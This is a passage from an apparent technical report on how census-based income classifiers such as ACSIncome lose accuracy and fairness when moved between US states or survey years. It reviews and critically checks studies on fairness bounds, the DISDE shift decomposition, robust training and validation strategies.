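Later studies tried to limit the damage to fairness in advance. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived a ceiling on the demographic parity gap in a target population. For two groups under covariate shift, it is

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ √(β(1 − β) × Var(ω)),

where the sum covers both groups. In each group, β is the share of people in the source with a positive prediction, and ω is the importance weight, calculated within that group. The reasoning is that the change in a group's rate of positive predictions equals the covariance between the weights and the predictions. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula.

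This bound is loose even for mild shifts. In a large sample, the variance of the weights equals n/ESS − 1, so it is 0.25 when the effective sample size is 80% of the records. If the model predicts a high income for 40% of each group, each square root is √(0.24 × 0.25), or about 0.245. The bound then allows the gap to grow by 49 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in ACSIncome, using men and women as the groups. They trained linear classifiers with many cut-offs on one state and tested them on another, or on the same state four years later. The bound above was useful for only some of the cut-offs. For the change from 2014 to 2018, they used a second bound that assumes label shift. This bound was larger than the real change in the gap, but of the right order of magnitude.

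To decide which assumption suited each split, they scored how much each variable had shifted. Between states, race scored 0.255 and working hours 0.036, while income scored only 0.0001. Between years, income scored 0.1 and every input scored less than 0.01. They concluded that the state splits were approximately covariate shifts and the year splits approximately label shifts.

The scores do not fully support either conclusion. A larger shift in race than in income does not establish that Y|X stayed the same between states. The bound on the demographic parity gap does not require Y|X to stay the same, because the gap does not depend on outcomes, so the bound's partial success between states is not evidence of covariate shift.

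Inflation changes the base rate by lifting people from just below $50,000 to just above it, but this is not a strict label shift. These people were among the best paid of the low earners and become the worst paid of the high earners, so the typical education, occupation and hours of both classes change.

### Training for fairness in other states

Another approach is to train a model that stays fair after transfer. *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses distributionally robust training, which minimises the worst-case loss over a set of distributions near the training data. The method penalises statistical dependence between a person's group and the model's prediction, and increases that penalty to allow for shift.

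In one experiment, they trained on California and tested on all 50 states, with four groups defined by race and sex. They measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of actual high earners the model identifies. They set every method to a gap of 0.02 in California. Across the states, the average gap ranged from 0.035 for the best robust version to 0.135 for the worst of the earlier methods. The non-robust method that theirs builds on had an average gap of 0.051. Accuracy averaged between 68% and 71%, about three or four points lower than in the training data.

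The best version is simpler than the worst-case description suggests. If ρ is the ordinary penalty and ε sets the size of the allowed shift, the worst-case penalty is

ρ + 2ε√ρ + ε².

This method uses no information about other states. It penalises the dependence found in California more heavily, especially when little of it remains. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also proved that suitable settings can reduce the demographic parity gap below any chosen level on any target. That guarantee alone is little evidence that the method is useful, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap on any target.

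Training in Utah, which had the largest initial equal opportunity gap, led to smaller gaps in other states than training in Virginia, which had the smallest. This comparison covers only the two states at the extremes, so the pattern may not hold in general.

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) examined whether the overall share of positive predictions stays steady as the racial mix changes. They trained models on California and tested them on 11 other states. The table gives the results for white and non-white people under demographic parity.

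| Model | Average racial gap | Largest distance from intended rate | Change in rate from 0% to 100% white, in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Constraint during training | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Correction after training | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.217 |
| New method | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.067 |

The last column contains values extrapolated from a straight line fitted across the states. The two standard fairness methods reduced the racial gap, but their overall rate of positive predictions varied more between states than the unconstrained model's. The new method, which also holds the overall rate close to a chosen level, came closest to that level.

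These figures also show that the other inputs differ between states within racial groups. If the states differed only in their racial mix, the last column would equal the racial gap, because moving from a wholly non-white to a wholly white population would change the rate by exactly that amount. For the correction after training, the two numbers are 0.040 and 0.217. Taturyan and colleagues likewise note that the real shifts do not exactly match the change in racial mix that their theory assumes.

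One possible explanation is that people of every race have lower predicted incomes in the whiter states. In the unconstrained model, the higher predictions for white people would partly offset this. A correction that removes the racial difference would also remove the offset.

### Survey weights, small states and privacy

The microdata are a sample, and each row has a person weight showing how many people it represents. Ding and colleagues state that the data represent the US population only if analysts use these weights. ACSIncome uses the weight only as a filter, keeping people whose weight is at least 1. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, which uses the 2018 California records, lists its lack of survey weights as a limitation.

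Survey weights make a state's sample resemble that state's population, while importance weights make the source resemble the target. An analyst needs both to estimate a model's error for the people of a new state. Without survey weights, a difference in who was sampled or who replied can look like a difference between the states themselves. It can even look like a Y|X shift if sampling or response rates vary with something the inputs omit, such as the county.

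Sample sizes also vary greatly between states. TIB's *ACSIncome* entry lists 195,665 rows for California in 2018, leaving an average of about 29,400 for each of the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. Ding and colleagues warn that some states have very few people from particular ethnic groups, so conclusions about those groups may be highly inaccurate. When *FedCF* divides the continental United States by state, it merges the nine racial categories into six.

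Accuracy estimates are usually precise enough. With 3,000 rows in a state and a fifth of them held back for testing, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Fairness gaps are much noisier because they depend on the smallest group. Suppose a test set contains 100 Black high earners and the model identifies half of them. The standard error of that share is 5 points. Because studies report absolute gaps, this noise alone would produce an average measured gap of about 4 points even if the true gap were zero. That is larger than the average gap of 3.5 points for the best robust method in *Dr. FERMI*, so part of the gaps measured there may be noise from small states.

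In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) demonstrated this instability on several datasets. They trained one model per dataset and measured its fairness on repeated random samples of 1,000 records. The results varied widely, although neither the model nor the population had changed.

The Census Bureau also alters the public records to protect privacy. It limits geographic detail, so researchers cannot freely divide the data by town or neighbourhood, and it caps extreme values. Ding and colleagues document an income cap of $4,209,995, which is far too high to affect who earns more than $50,000. The bureau also fills in some missing answers, which is a greater concern for studies of Y|X because an estimated income reflects the bureau's method as well as the person's actual pay.

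### Survey years after 2018

Most published results still describe the labour market before the pandemic. DataResponsibly's *ACSIncomeDataset*, a software wrapper for the task, lists only the survey years 2014 to 2018. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) built 120 fairness tasks from the 2018 survey data for eight states.

Researchers can build later versions because the survey has continued. The survey year is a setting in socialfoundations' *folktexts.acs package*, a companion to Folktables. However, the public files from 2019 onwards record household relationships in a new column with different codes, which an analyst has to translate to reproduce the original ten inputs.

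The 2020 data need separate treatment because the pandemic disrupted the survey and made its respondents less representative. The Census Bureau therefore replaced its standard one-year estimates with experimental ones. OEC's *US Census ACS State Profiles*, a collection of one-year state figures from 2005 to 2023, omits 2020. A researcher can avoid that year by training on 2019 and testing on 2021 or later, but this makes the fixed threshold a bigger problem, because US prices rose much faster after 2020 than between 2014 and 2018.

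## How much of the shift lies in the inputs and how much in the outcomes

Inflation, state laws and missing columns are reasons to expect Y|X shift in the census splits, but they don't show how large it is. To measure it, a researcher needs outcomes from both the source and the target, and can then divide a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to a different mix of inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs.

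### Dividing the loss into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method for this called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. Y|X can only be compared for inputs that occur in both datasets. If the source contains nobody over 25, it has no error rate for 40-year-olds to set against the target's. DISDE therefore compares outcomes on an artificial mix of inputs, the shared distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both datasets:

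s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Here q is the source density and p the target density. An input that is missing from either dataset gets no weight at all.

The researcher first records the model's losses on labelled records from both datasets, using source records that the model did not train on. The researcher then trains a domain classifier to predict from the inputs alone whether a record comes from the source or the target. Let π(x) be its estimated probability that a record with inputs x comes from the target. If the two datasets are the same size, each source record gets the weight π(x) and each target record gets 1 − π(x). If they differ in size, and α is the target's share of all the records, the researcher divides both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)). The weighted average losses estimate the model's error on the shared distribution, once with source outcomes and once with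 target outcomes.

For datasets of equal size, DISDE's weights never exceed 1. The importance weight for the same record, π(x)/(1 − π(x)), reaches 99 when π(x) is 0.99. DISDE thus avoids the huge weights that can greatly reduce the effective sample size.

Let e_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at x with source outcomes, and e_P(x) its expected loss at x with target outcomes. The change in error from source to target is the sum of three terms:

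- source inputs to shared inputs: E_S[e_Q(X)] − E_Q[e_Q(X)]
- Y|X change on shared inputs: E_S[e_P(X) − e_Q(X)]
- shared inputs to target inputs: E_P[e_P(X)] − E_S[e_P(X)]

The invented populations with groups A and B from the start of the report show how this works. The table gives the rise in the fixed rule's error, in rounded percentage points.

| | Total rise | Source to shared inputs | Changed outcomes | Shared to target inputs |
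|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 (covariate shift) | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Target 2 (changed behaviour in A) | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Strict label shift | 7.7 | 1.8 | 6.2 | −0.2 |

For Target 1, the shared distribution is half A and half B, and the whole rise comes from the inputs. For Target 2, the whole rise comes from the outcomes. The strict label shift also appears mostly as a Y|X shift. This is correct by definition, because the chance of a positive outcome changes within each group, so a large Y|X term does not rule out label shift. Cai and colleagues note that a researcher can use the outcome Y in place of X throughout the method. The decomposition then measures how much of the loss comes from the class proportions.

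### Tests on shifts with a known cause

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on 2018 census data, with models that predict whether a person is employed. In one test, they trained on West Virginia and tested on Maryland, and deliberately left education out of the inputs. Marylanders tend to be more educated than West Virginians, and education affects employment, so the omission creates a Y|X shift. In two other tests, they created a covariate shift by selecting people by age. The table shows the estimated loss of accuracy in percentage points.

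| Source and target | Source to shared inputs | Changed outcomes | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method found the right cause each time, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 1.3 points. After Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%, matching the original model's accuracy in West Virginia.

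The best remedy may depend on which of the three terms is large. Namkoong's 2024 slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, recommend reweighting the source when the source-to-shared term is large. When the Y|X term is large, they recommend collecting new data or changing the inputs, and when the shared-to-target term is large, collecting labelled examples of the kinds of record that the source lacks.

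### Limits of the decomposition

DISDE cannot measure Y|X shift among inputs that only one dataset contains. In the test where the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, the shared distribution includes nobody older, so DISDE counts all the extra errors on older people as input shift. That is correct there, because the researchers had selected people by age. In a natural shift, target people unlike anyone in the source data might also have different outcomes from similar, unsampled people in the source population, but DISDE would still count their errors as input shift. If the two datasets share no inputs, the decomposition isn't valid.

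A weak domain classifier causes the opposite error. If it learns nothing and gives every record the same probability, all the weights are equal. The estimated errors on the shared distribution are then the original source and target errors, and DISDE attributes the entire loss to Y|X. A study that reports a large Y|X share should therefore show that its domain classifier can detect the differences in inputs.

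Y|X can change even when the Y|X term is zero, because the method measures only the effect on one model's average error. Suppose a model predicts "no" for one group and "yes" for another group of the same size. If the positive rate rises from 10% to 20% in the "no" group and from 80% to 90% in the "yes" group, the error rate rises by 10 points in the first and falls by 10 points in the second, so the average error stays the same.

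The result also depends on how the researcher represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use in satellite images, using the features each network had learned in place of X. The ordinary network lost about 7.4 points, almost all of it from a changed mix of features. The other network, trained to make source and target features look alike, lost about 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from changed outcomes for the same features. That training had mostly moved the loss into the Y|X term.

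### Attributions for the census splits

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to WhyShift, their collection of tabular shifts, which includes ACSIncome, two other census tasks, taxi journeys and traffic accidents. They decomposed the loss of their best XGBoost model for each pair of source and target. The table shows the pairs they selected and California to South Dakota, which appeared in the first version of their paper, from July 2023.

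| Task | Source and target | Loss in points | Share due to changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Taxi journey time | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
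| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Income (artificial shift) | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs to cover a wide range of Y|X shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. More broadly, they found that among pairs that lost more than 8 points, Y|X shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%.

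The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear. The conference paper gives it as 169, but 147 of 169 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%, so neither gives 87.2%. The number 169 matches all the possible pairs in the six natural settings: 50 for each of the three census tasks split by state, 13 for accidents, 3 for taxis and 3 for survey years. The percentages probably refer to a smaller group that lost more than 8 points. The paper's introduction and Namkoong's slides give 80% instead of 87.2%. Y|X shift accounts for most of the loss in a large majority of pairs under either figure.

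The pairs are also concentrated in a few source states. Of the 169, 150 start from one of three states (California for income, Mississippi for moving house and Nebraska for public insurance), so an unusual feature of one state could affect up to 50 results. Because pairs with small losses are left out, the percentages describe damaging shifts rather than all shifts between states.

The November 2024 revision of Liu and colleagues' paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 60,000 model configurations instead of 86,000. Its abstract keeps the conclusion that Y|X shifts are the most prevalent but gives no attribution percentages.

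The results for states conflict with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that splits by state are approximately covariate shifts. DISDE gives better evidence on this question because it compares outcomes for similar people.

The evidence about time is much weaker. In New York between 2010 and 2017, the shift was mainly in the inputs, but this is one task in one state. New York gave public insurance to many poor adults before the federal expansion of Medicaid in 2014, so its rules probably changed less than those of many other states. The result is also weak evidence about ACSIncome, where inflation changes the real value of the fixed $50,000 threshold.

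Eligibility rules may also explain the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana. According to Namkoong's slides, the relationship between income and insurance changed most. Louisiana expanded Medicaid in 2016 and Nebraska only in 2020, so the two states had different rules in data from between those years.

Splits by demographic group seem to contain less Y|X shift. In five common datasets, including ACSIncome, Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group defined by race and sex and tested them on the smallest. They measured relative regret, which is the percentage by which a model's error on the smallest group exceeds the lowest error that the same type of model can achieve on that group. If the trained model misclassifies 30% of the group's records and the best model misclassifies 20%, the relative regret is 50%. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, which suggests that the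 relationship between inputs and outcomes was largely the same in both groups.

### English ability as a missing input

Liu and colleagues removed part of the Y|X shift between California and Puerto Rico by adding English ability, a survey answer that ACSIncome leaves out, as an input. Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico. With the added input, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points there, but there was no significant benefit in South Dakota.

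The accuracies in the conference paper imply slightly different losses. They are 81.4% and 71.8% before the change and 81.5% and 79.7% after it, which give losses of 9.6 and 1.8 points. The accuracies in the first version, 81.7% and 71.4% before and 81.8% and 79.7% after, match the stated losses. The improvement is about 8 points in both versions.

English ability added only about 0.1 points of accuracy in California, so a developer who chose inputs by their value in the source would probably have discarded it. It helped only in a population with a very different distribution of English ability.

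The difference in English ability between California and Puerto Rico is a real example of a covariate shift in an unrecorded column becoming a Y|X shift in the table. It does not show that language caused the difference in income. If English ability is added to the table, a model trained in California can learn that people with limited English tend to earn less, and it will then predict lower incomes for many people in Puerto Rico. Those predictions will be more accurate even if incomes there are lower for other reasons, such as local wages. In that case, English ability would be useful mainly as an indicator of where a person lives. Comparing fluent English speakers in Puerto Rico with similar Californians would help distinguish these explanations. If language were the main cause, the two groups should have similar chances of earning over $50,000.

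### Finding the people whose outcomes differ

A search for the groups of people with the largest Y|X shift had led Liu and colleagues to look at English ability. The search uses the DISDE weights to give source and target records the same mix of inputs. It then trains one model on the weighted source records and another on the weighted target records. Where their predictions for the same inputs differ greatly, Y|X has probably changed. The search then fits a small decision tree to predict the size of the difference, and the tree's branches describe the affected groups by their recorded inputs.

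For California and Puerto Rico, the search with XGBoost found a group of college-educated people who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues reasoned that language could affect pay in these jobs because they require communication.

The search locates the difference but not its cause, and the fixed income threshold could produce the same pattern if these professionals typically earn somewhat more than $50,000 in California and somewhat less in Puerto Rico.

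Knowing the location can still be useful. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the Californian training data, drawn either from the whole population or only from the identified group. Records from the group improved accuracy more across the five types of model tested. Liu and colleagues present the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and the method needs labelled target records before it can be used to choose which others to collect.

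### Measuring both shifts without overlap

Other researchers have tried to define Y|X shift even where the inputs don't overlap. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) explains why earlier definitions fail there. The probability of an outcome is arbitrary for inputs that never occur, so an average that includes those inputs can take almost any value.

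*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) compares nearby records instead of identical ones. Its final version uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability between points over the shortest average distance. The covariate shift is that average distance plus a small penalty that makes the solution unique. The solution also pairs source inputs with target inputs, and the Y|X shift is the average difference between the outcome distributions of each pair. For a yes-or-no outcome, that difference is the gap between the two probabilities of a positive outcome.

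This measure is defined even without overlap, but it can be above zero when Y|X has not changed, so a positive value does not refute the covariate shift assumption. In Target 1 of the invented example, the optimal solution moves 60% of the probability from group A to group B, where the chance of a positive is 40 percentage points higher. Ignoring the small penalty, the measured Y|X shift is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In Target 2, no probability moves, but the chance of a positive rises by 30 points for the 80% of people in group A, so the measured shift is again 0.24. Only the covariate part of the measure distinguishes the two targets.

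Chen and Xia's estimator can also be biased on census records, because it compares the actual outcomes of paired records when the chance of each outcome is unknown. Suppose that everyone in both datasets has a 20% chance of a high income. Two unrelated people will have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the estimated Y|X shift will be about 0.32 even though there is none. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is limited when the inputs almost determine the outcome. But in ACSIncome even a good model misclassifies about a fifth of people, so the bias could be large.

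Chen and Xia also use the two measures to derive an upper limit on target error:

target error ≤ source error + a × covariate shift + b × Y|X shift.

The constant b reflects how quickly the loss can change with the outcome, and a also depends on how quickly the model's prediction can change with the inputs. Boosted trees' predictions jump at each split, so there is no finite limit on how quickly they can change with continuous inputs. Chen and Xia tested the method on enzymes, images and artificial data, and the estimated error limits generally followed the actual errors. In the enzyme test, which used 60 families as the source and 120 others as targets, they attributed the models' poor performance mainly to Y|X shift. The enzyme data are tabular, but the results do not show how well the method would work on data with outcomes as unpredictable as those in the census or bank records.

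### Explaining changes in predictions

Some methods explain only the part of a change that comes from the inputs. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's average prediction changes between two datasets, for example why a bank's model approves more loans than before, by attributing the change to a few easily described groups.

Suppose a model gives part-time workers a 10% chance of a high income, full-time workers without a degree 30%, and full-time workers with a degree 70%. The share of people who work full time rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of full-time workers with a degree rises from 40% to 50%. The average prediction then rises from 28% to 34%. If the analyst changes working hours before degrees, hours account for 3.6 points of the rise. In the reverse order, they account for 4.0 points. The method averages each factor's contribution over all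 orders, which is known as the Shapley value, and attributes 3.8 points to hours and 2.2 to degrees.

Bewley and colleagues take the groups from the branches of a decision tree. For a forest or boosted model, they choose the single tree that leaves the least of the change in predictions unexplained, and for a neural network they build a tree to approximate the change. They tested the method on 250 shifts between random combinations of state and year in the five Folktables tasks. For every type of model, less than 6% of the change remained unexplained on average.

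A fixed model's average prediction, like its demographic parity gap, does not depend on outcomes, so Y|X shift cannot change it. The 94% figure therefore does not mean that changes in inputs explain 94% of the shift in the census data.

### What a change in the base rate can reveal

A base-rate change is easier to measure than a Y|X shift but harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), source accuracy and the change in label distribution together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy. So the change in base rate helps predict how much accuracy a model will lose, but it doesn't identify the cause of the loss, as Targets 1 and 2 illustrate.

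If the distribution of inputs has not changed, any change in the base rate must come from Y|X. If the inputs have changed, the change in the base rate sets a minimum for how much they must have changed under covariate shift. In the last year of the bank's private data, the share of contacts that ended in a sale was 29.8 percentage points higher than before. For covariate shift alone to cause this, the recorded inputs must define some group of clients whose share of the contacts changed by at least 29.8 points. The best possible domain classifier would then correctly identify the period of at least 65% of contacts, given equal numbers from each period. If it could not reach that accuracy, Y|X must have changed, but reaching it would leave both explanations possible.

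An analyst with a well-calibrated source model and good overlap can divide the base-rate change directly. Let η_Q(x) be the chance of a positive at x in the source, and η_P(x) the chance in the target. Then

target base rate − source base rate = (E_P[η_Q(X)] − E_Q[η_Q(X)]) + E_P[η_P(X) − η_Q(X)].

The bracketed difference is the change that the source model predicts from the new inputs, and the rest is Y|X shift. For the bank, this calculation requires the average predicted probability of a sale in the last year. The neural network's 38% figure for predicted sales is the share of scores above 0.5, not the average probability. Because the network was constantly retrained, its predictions also do not isolate the effect of the inputs.

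None of the studies of the bank's calls described above separates the two types of shift, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues decomposed Bank Marketing. The older public file has enough data to try the separation, since even the period after the first 18 months has 3,118 contacts with outcomes. The analyst would have to remove call duration, because keeping it could make a Y|X shift look like an input shift.

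Whether to include the economic indicators is a harder choice, because including them would leave DISDE with little or no shared distribution on which to compare outcomes. Without them, a large Y|X term could arise either because clients had become more willing to save at any given interest rate or because rates fell and clients responded as they would have before.

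## Comparisons of classifiers trained in one place or period and tested in another

Much of the loss between states comes from changed outcomes, so reweighting the source data can't be expected to repair it. Training methods meant to keep a classifier accurate on unseen targets did no better than ordinary methods in the largest comparisons.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the source. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which *Dr. FERMI* applied to fairness, looks for the lowest loss on the worst distribution in a set. *DRO* (2025), which describes a software library for these methods, gives an objective that can be written as

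min over h of [ max over D in B of E_D[loss(h)] ].

B is the ambiguity set, which contains the distribution of the source data and those near it. The inner maximum finds the distribution D in B on which classifier h does worst, and the outer minimum finds the h whose worst result is best.

Suppose Model 1 misclassifies 10% of group A and 40% of group B, while Model 2 misclassifies 20% and 25%. If group A makes up 80% of the source, the error is 16% for Model 1 and 21% for Model 2, so ordinary training selects Model 1. If the ambiguity set contains every possible mix of the two groups, the worst-case error is 40% for Model 1 and 25% for Model 2, so DRO selects Model 2. Model 2 has the lower error on the target only if group A makes up less than 60% of it. If people within a group start to behave differently, the target is outside the ambiguity set and the worst-case limit no longer applies.

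Many versions of DRO don't use groups. They allow any reweighting of the source records that stays close enough to equal weights, for example one whose weights have a variance of at most v. With v = 1, the set includes every reweighting that keeps the effective sample size at half the records or more. For a classifier with error rate e, the worst case in this set is

e + √(v × e(1 − e)), provided that e is at most 1/(1 + v).

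With v = 1, an error of 20% becomes a worst case of 60%, reached by giving each misclassified record a weight of 3 and every other record a weight of 0.5. This 40-point increase is far larger than the losses of about 10 points that Liu and colleagues measured for classifiers trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico and South Dakota.

The formula also suggests why this kind of DRO may achieve little. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error e, so the same classifier minimizes both. In practice, developers train on a smoother loss, and the classifier with the lowest average loss may not have the lowest worst-case loss. DRO then gives more weight to the records with the largest losses. In ACSIncome, many of these records belong to people whose income is unusual for their recorded inputs, and these people may not resemble the population of any other state.

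### Robust methods and ordinary methods

In the August 2025 revision of their WhyShift study, Liu and colleagues compared 45 methods on 172 source-target pairs from 8 datasets, using 90,000 model configurations. Robust methods had no advantage over ordinary ones. The class of model, such as a tree ensemble or a neural network, and how its settings were tuned mattered more.

The original 2023 version, which tested 22 methods, gives some idea of why. DRO's results varied greatly with its settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one pair to another. Tree ensembles were competitive but still lost a lot of accuracy. Methods designed for fairness or for rare classes did about as well as the XGBoost models they were built on. Existing robust methods also lost much of their accuracy on the artificial age shift, where only the inputs changed, so Y|X shift can't be the whole explanation for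 the poor results of robust training.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reached a similar conclusion with a different design. It compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks, including predicting hospital readmission, voting and income. It tuned each method with 100 trials and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source data. No method consistently beat the standard tree ensembles XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Some robust methods had a smaller gap between source and target accuracy, but only because they did worse on the source. Methods designed for changes in the share of positives often did worse on both.

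This comparison partly reflects differences in model class rather than robustness, because the researchers applied DRO to ordinary neural networks, while the strongest baselines were tree-based models. They also tried combining robust training with more specialised networks, but the initial results didn't change the overall conclusion.

The TableShift income task uses US census data but differs from the standard ACSIncome task. Classifiers predict whether income is at least $56,000, and they are trained on several census regions and tested on a held-out region. The best tuned tree model's accuracy fell by 1.25 percentage points on the held-out region, with a standard error of 0.2 points. This was the smallest drop among the 15 tasks. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the voting task and 2.4 points on the food stamps task, the other two tasks split by region.

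These losses are much smaller than the one from California to Puerto Rico, but the two designs measure different things. Training data from several regions covers more local labour markets than data from California alone. The loss on a regional target is also an average over its states. If one of nine equally large states loses 10 points and the others lose nothing, the regional loss is only 1.1 points.

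TableShift also includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so its losses, like those of the pairs that Liu and colleagues selected, are not typical of a randomly chosen border. The regional design more closely resembles the situation of a company with national data that expands into a new area, while single pairs are better for finding cases where a model fails badly. Testing methods that learn from differences between regions requires a source with several regions, because those methods need at least two groups in the training data.

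### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between source accuracy and target accuracy across all its tasks and methods, and concluded that improving a model on the source is likely to improve it on the target too.

A correlation between source and target scores across tasks can mislead someone choosing a model for one task. For example, two models might score 90% and 91% on the source but 88% and 86% on the target for an easy task, and 70% and 71% on the source but 66% and 64% on the target for a hard one. The correlation over all four results is 0.99 because both models score higher on the easy task, in both the source and the target. Yet on each task, the model with the better source score does worse on the target.

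Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the relationship within each pair of source and target, using 22 methods with 200 configurations each. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains. The last column converts R² into the chance that, of two randomly chosen configurations, the one more accurate on the source is also more accurate on the target. These chances are approximate because the conversion assumes a positive correlation and normally distributed accuracies.

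| Task | Source and target | Share of loss due to changed outcomes | R² | Chance that the better source model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (artificial shift) | Younger to older Californians | 0% | 0.841 | 87% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.749 | 83% |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 60% | 0.038 | 56% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 0.379 | 71% |
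| Income | California to South Dakota | 65% | 0.501 | 75% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 0.371 | 71% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.191 | 64% |
| Taxi journey time | New York City to Bogotá | 100% | 0.511 | 75% |

Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the two cases where the loss came mainly from the inputs, and less well in the other six. Among those six, R² did not fall consistently as the Y|X share rose. The taxi data had the largest share and the highest R², while the accident data had the smallest share and almost no correlation. Liu and colleagues compared California's two targets and linked the lower R² for Puerto Rico to its stronger Y|X shift, but two targets are too few to establish a trend. R² also depends on which models the researchers include, and erratic DRO configurations could have lowered it.

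A developer who has only source data should still prefer a model with much higher source accuracy, since even for Puerto Rico that model would be more accurate on the target more often than not. Small differences in source accuracy are a weak guide, however. The percentages in the table are for random configurations, some of them badly tuned. A developer usually chooses among a few good models with similar source accuracies, so the chance of choosing correctly is nearer to 50%. The ranking of models also changed in the last year of the bank's private data. Developers therefore have good reason to keep several good candidates until some target outcomes are available.

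### A small number of target labels

Even a few target outcomes can help with this choice. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small labelled validation set from the target was very useful. But with 32 records, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If two models disagree on a tenth of all records, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of nearly 6 points. So 32 labels may be enough to reject a model that fails badly in the new state, but not to choose between two good ones.

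Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used 32 target labels differently. They wrote each census record as text, giving the name and value of each input, and used a language model to convert the text into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings from the source state and adjusted it with 32 labelled records from the target state. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would partly make up for information missing from the table.

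The comparison covered 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations, tested on 2,550 pairs of states for each of three census tasks, or 7,650 pairs in all. The main score is the share of pairs in which the embedding method came first, counting only pairs in which the best method beat the second best by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Embeddings, without adjustment | Embeddings, adjusted on 32 target records |
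|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

These shares measure how often the embeddings won, not by how much, and they exclude comparisons with close results. The unadjusted models also used 32 target labels to select their settings, so the first column does not show how well embeddings perform without target labels. For income, the adjustment hardly changed the share of wins.

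For public insurance, Zeng and colleagues also report that the adjustment improved performance by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs and by 5.4 points over the worst 500. The gain was larger where the Y|X shift was stronger. Each state appears in 100 of the pairs for a task, so the results provide much less evidence than 2,550 independent results would.

With the adjustment, adding an embedding of the Wikipedia text about each state's economy raised the F1 score for public insurance by another 1.4 points on average. This fits the idea that the table lacks information about the states, although the researchers found that choosing the most useful text took considerable work.

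On the moving-house and public-insurance tasks, using 32 of 64 target labels to adjust the model and the other 32 to select its settings worked better than using all 64 for selection.

### Validation when the data change over time

A developer who has no target labels can still change which source records they hold out for validation, while keeping later data for the final test.

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that validating on a random split of the source records gave better results on later test data than validating on the most recent ones, even though the most recent records come closest to future conditions. They used the eight industrial datasets in TabReD, mentioned earlier, and changed only how they divided the records from before the test period. Methods that predict by looking up similar past records gained the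 most.

Cai and Ye identified two causes. Holding back the newest records leaves a gap between the training data and the test period, so the model never learns from the most relevant examples. The validation set can also differ from the training data less than the test set does, so the developer chooses settings that suit a milder shift. Cai and Ye varied the gap while keeping the validation and test sets fixed, and tested the validation bias separately.

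Random validation gave unstable results. Cai and Ye also found that it mattered little whether the validation records were older or newer than the training records, so a developer can hold back older records for validation and train on the newest. Their improved split by date, which uses this finding, performed about as well as random validation and was more stable.

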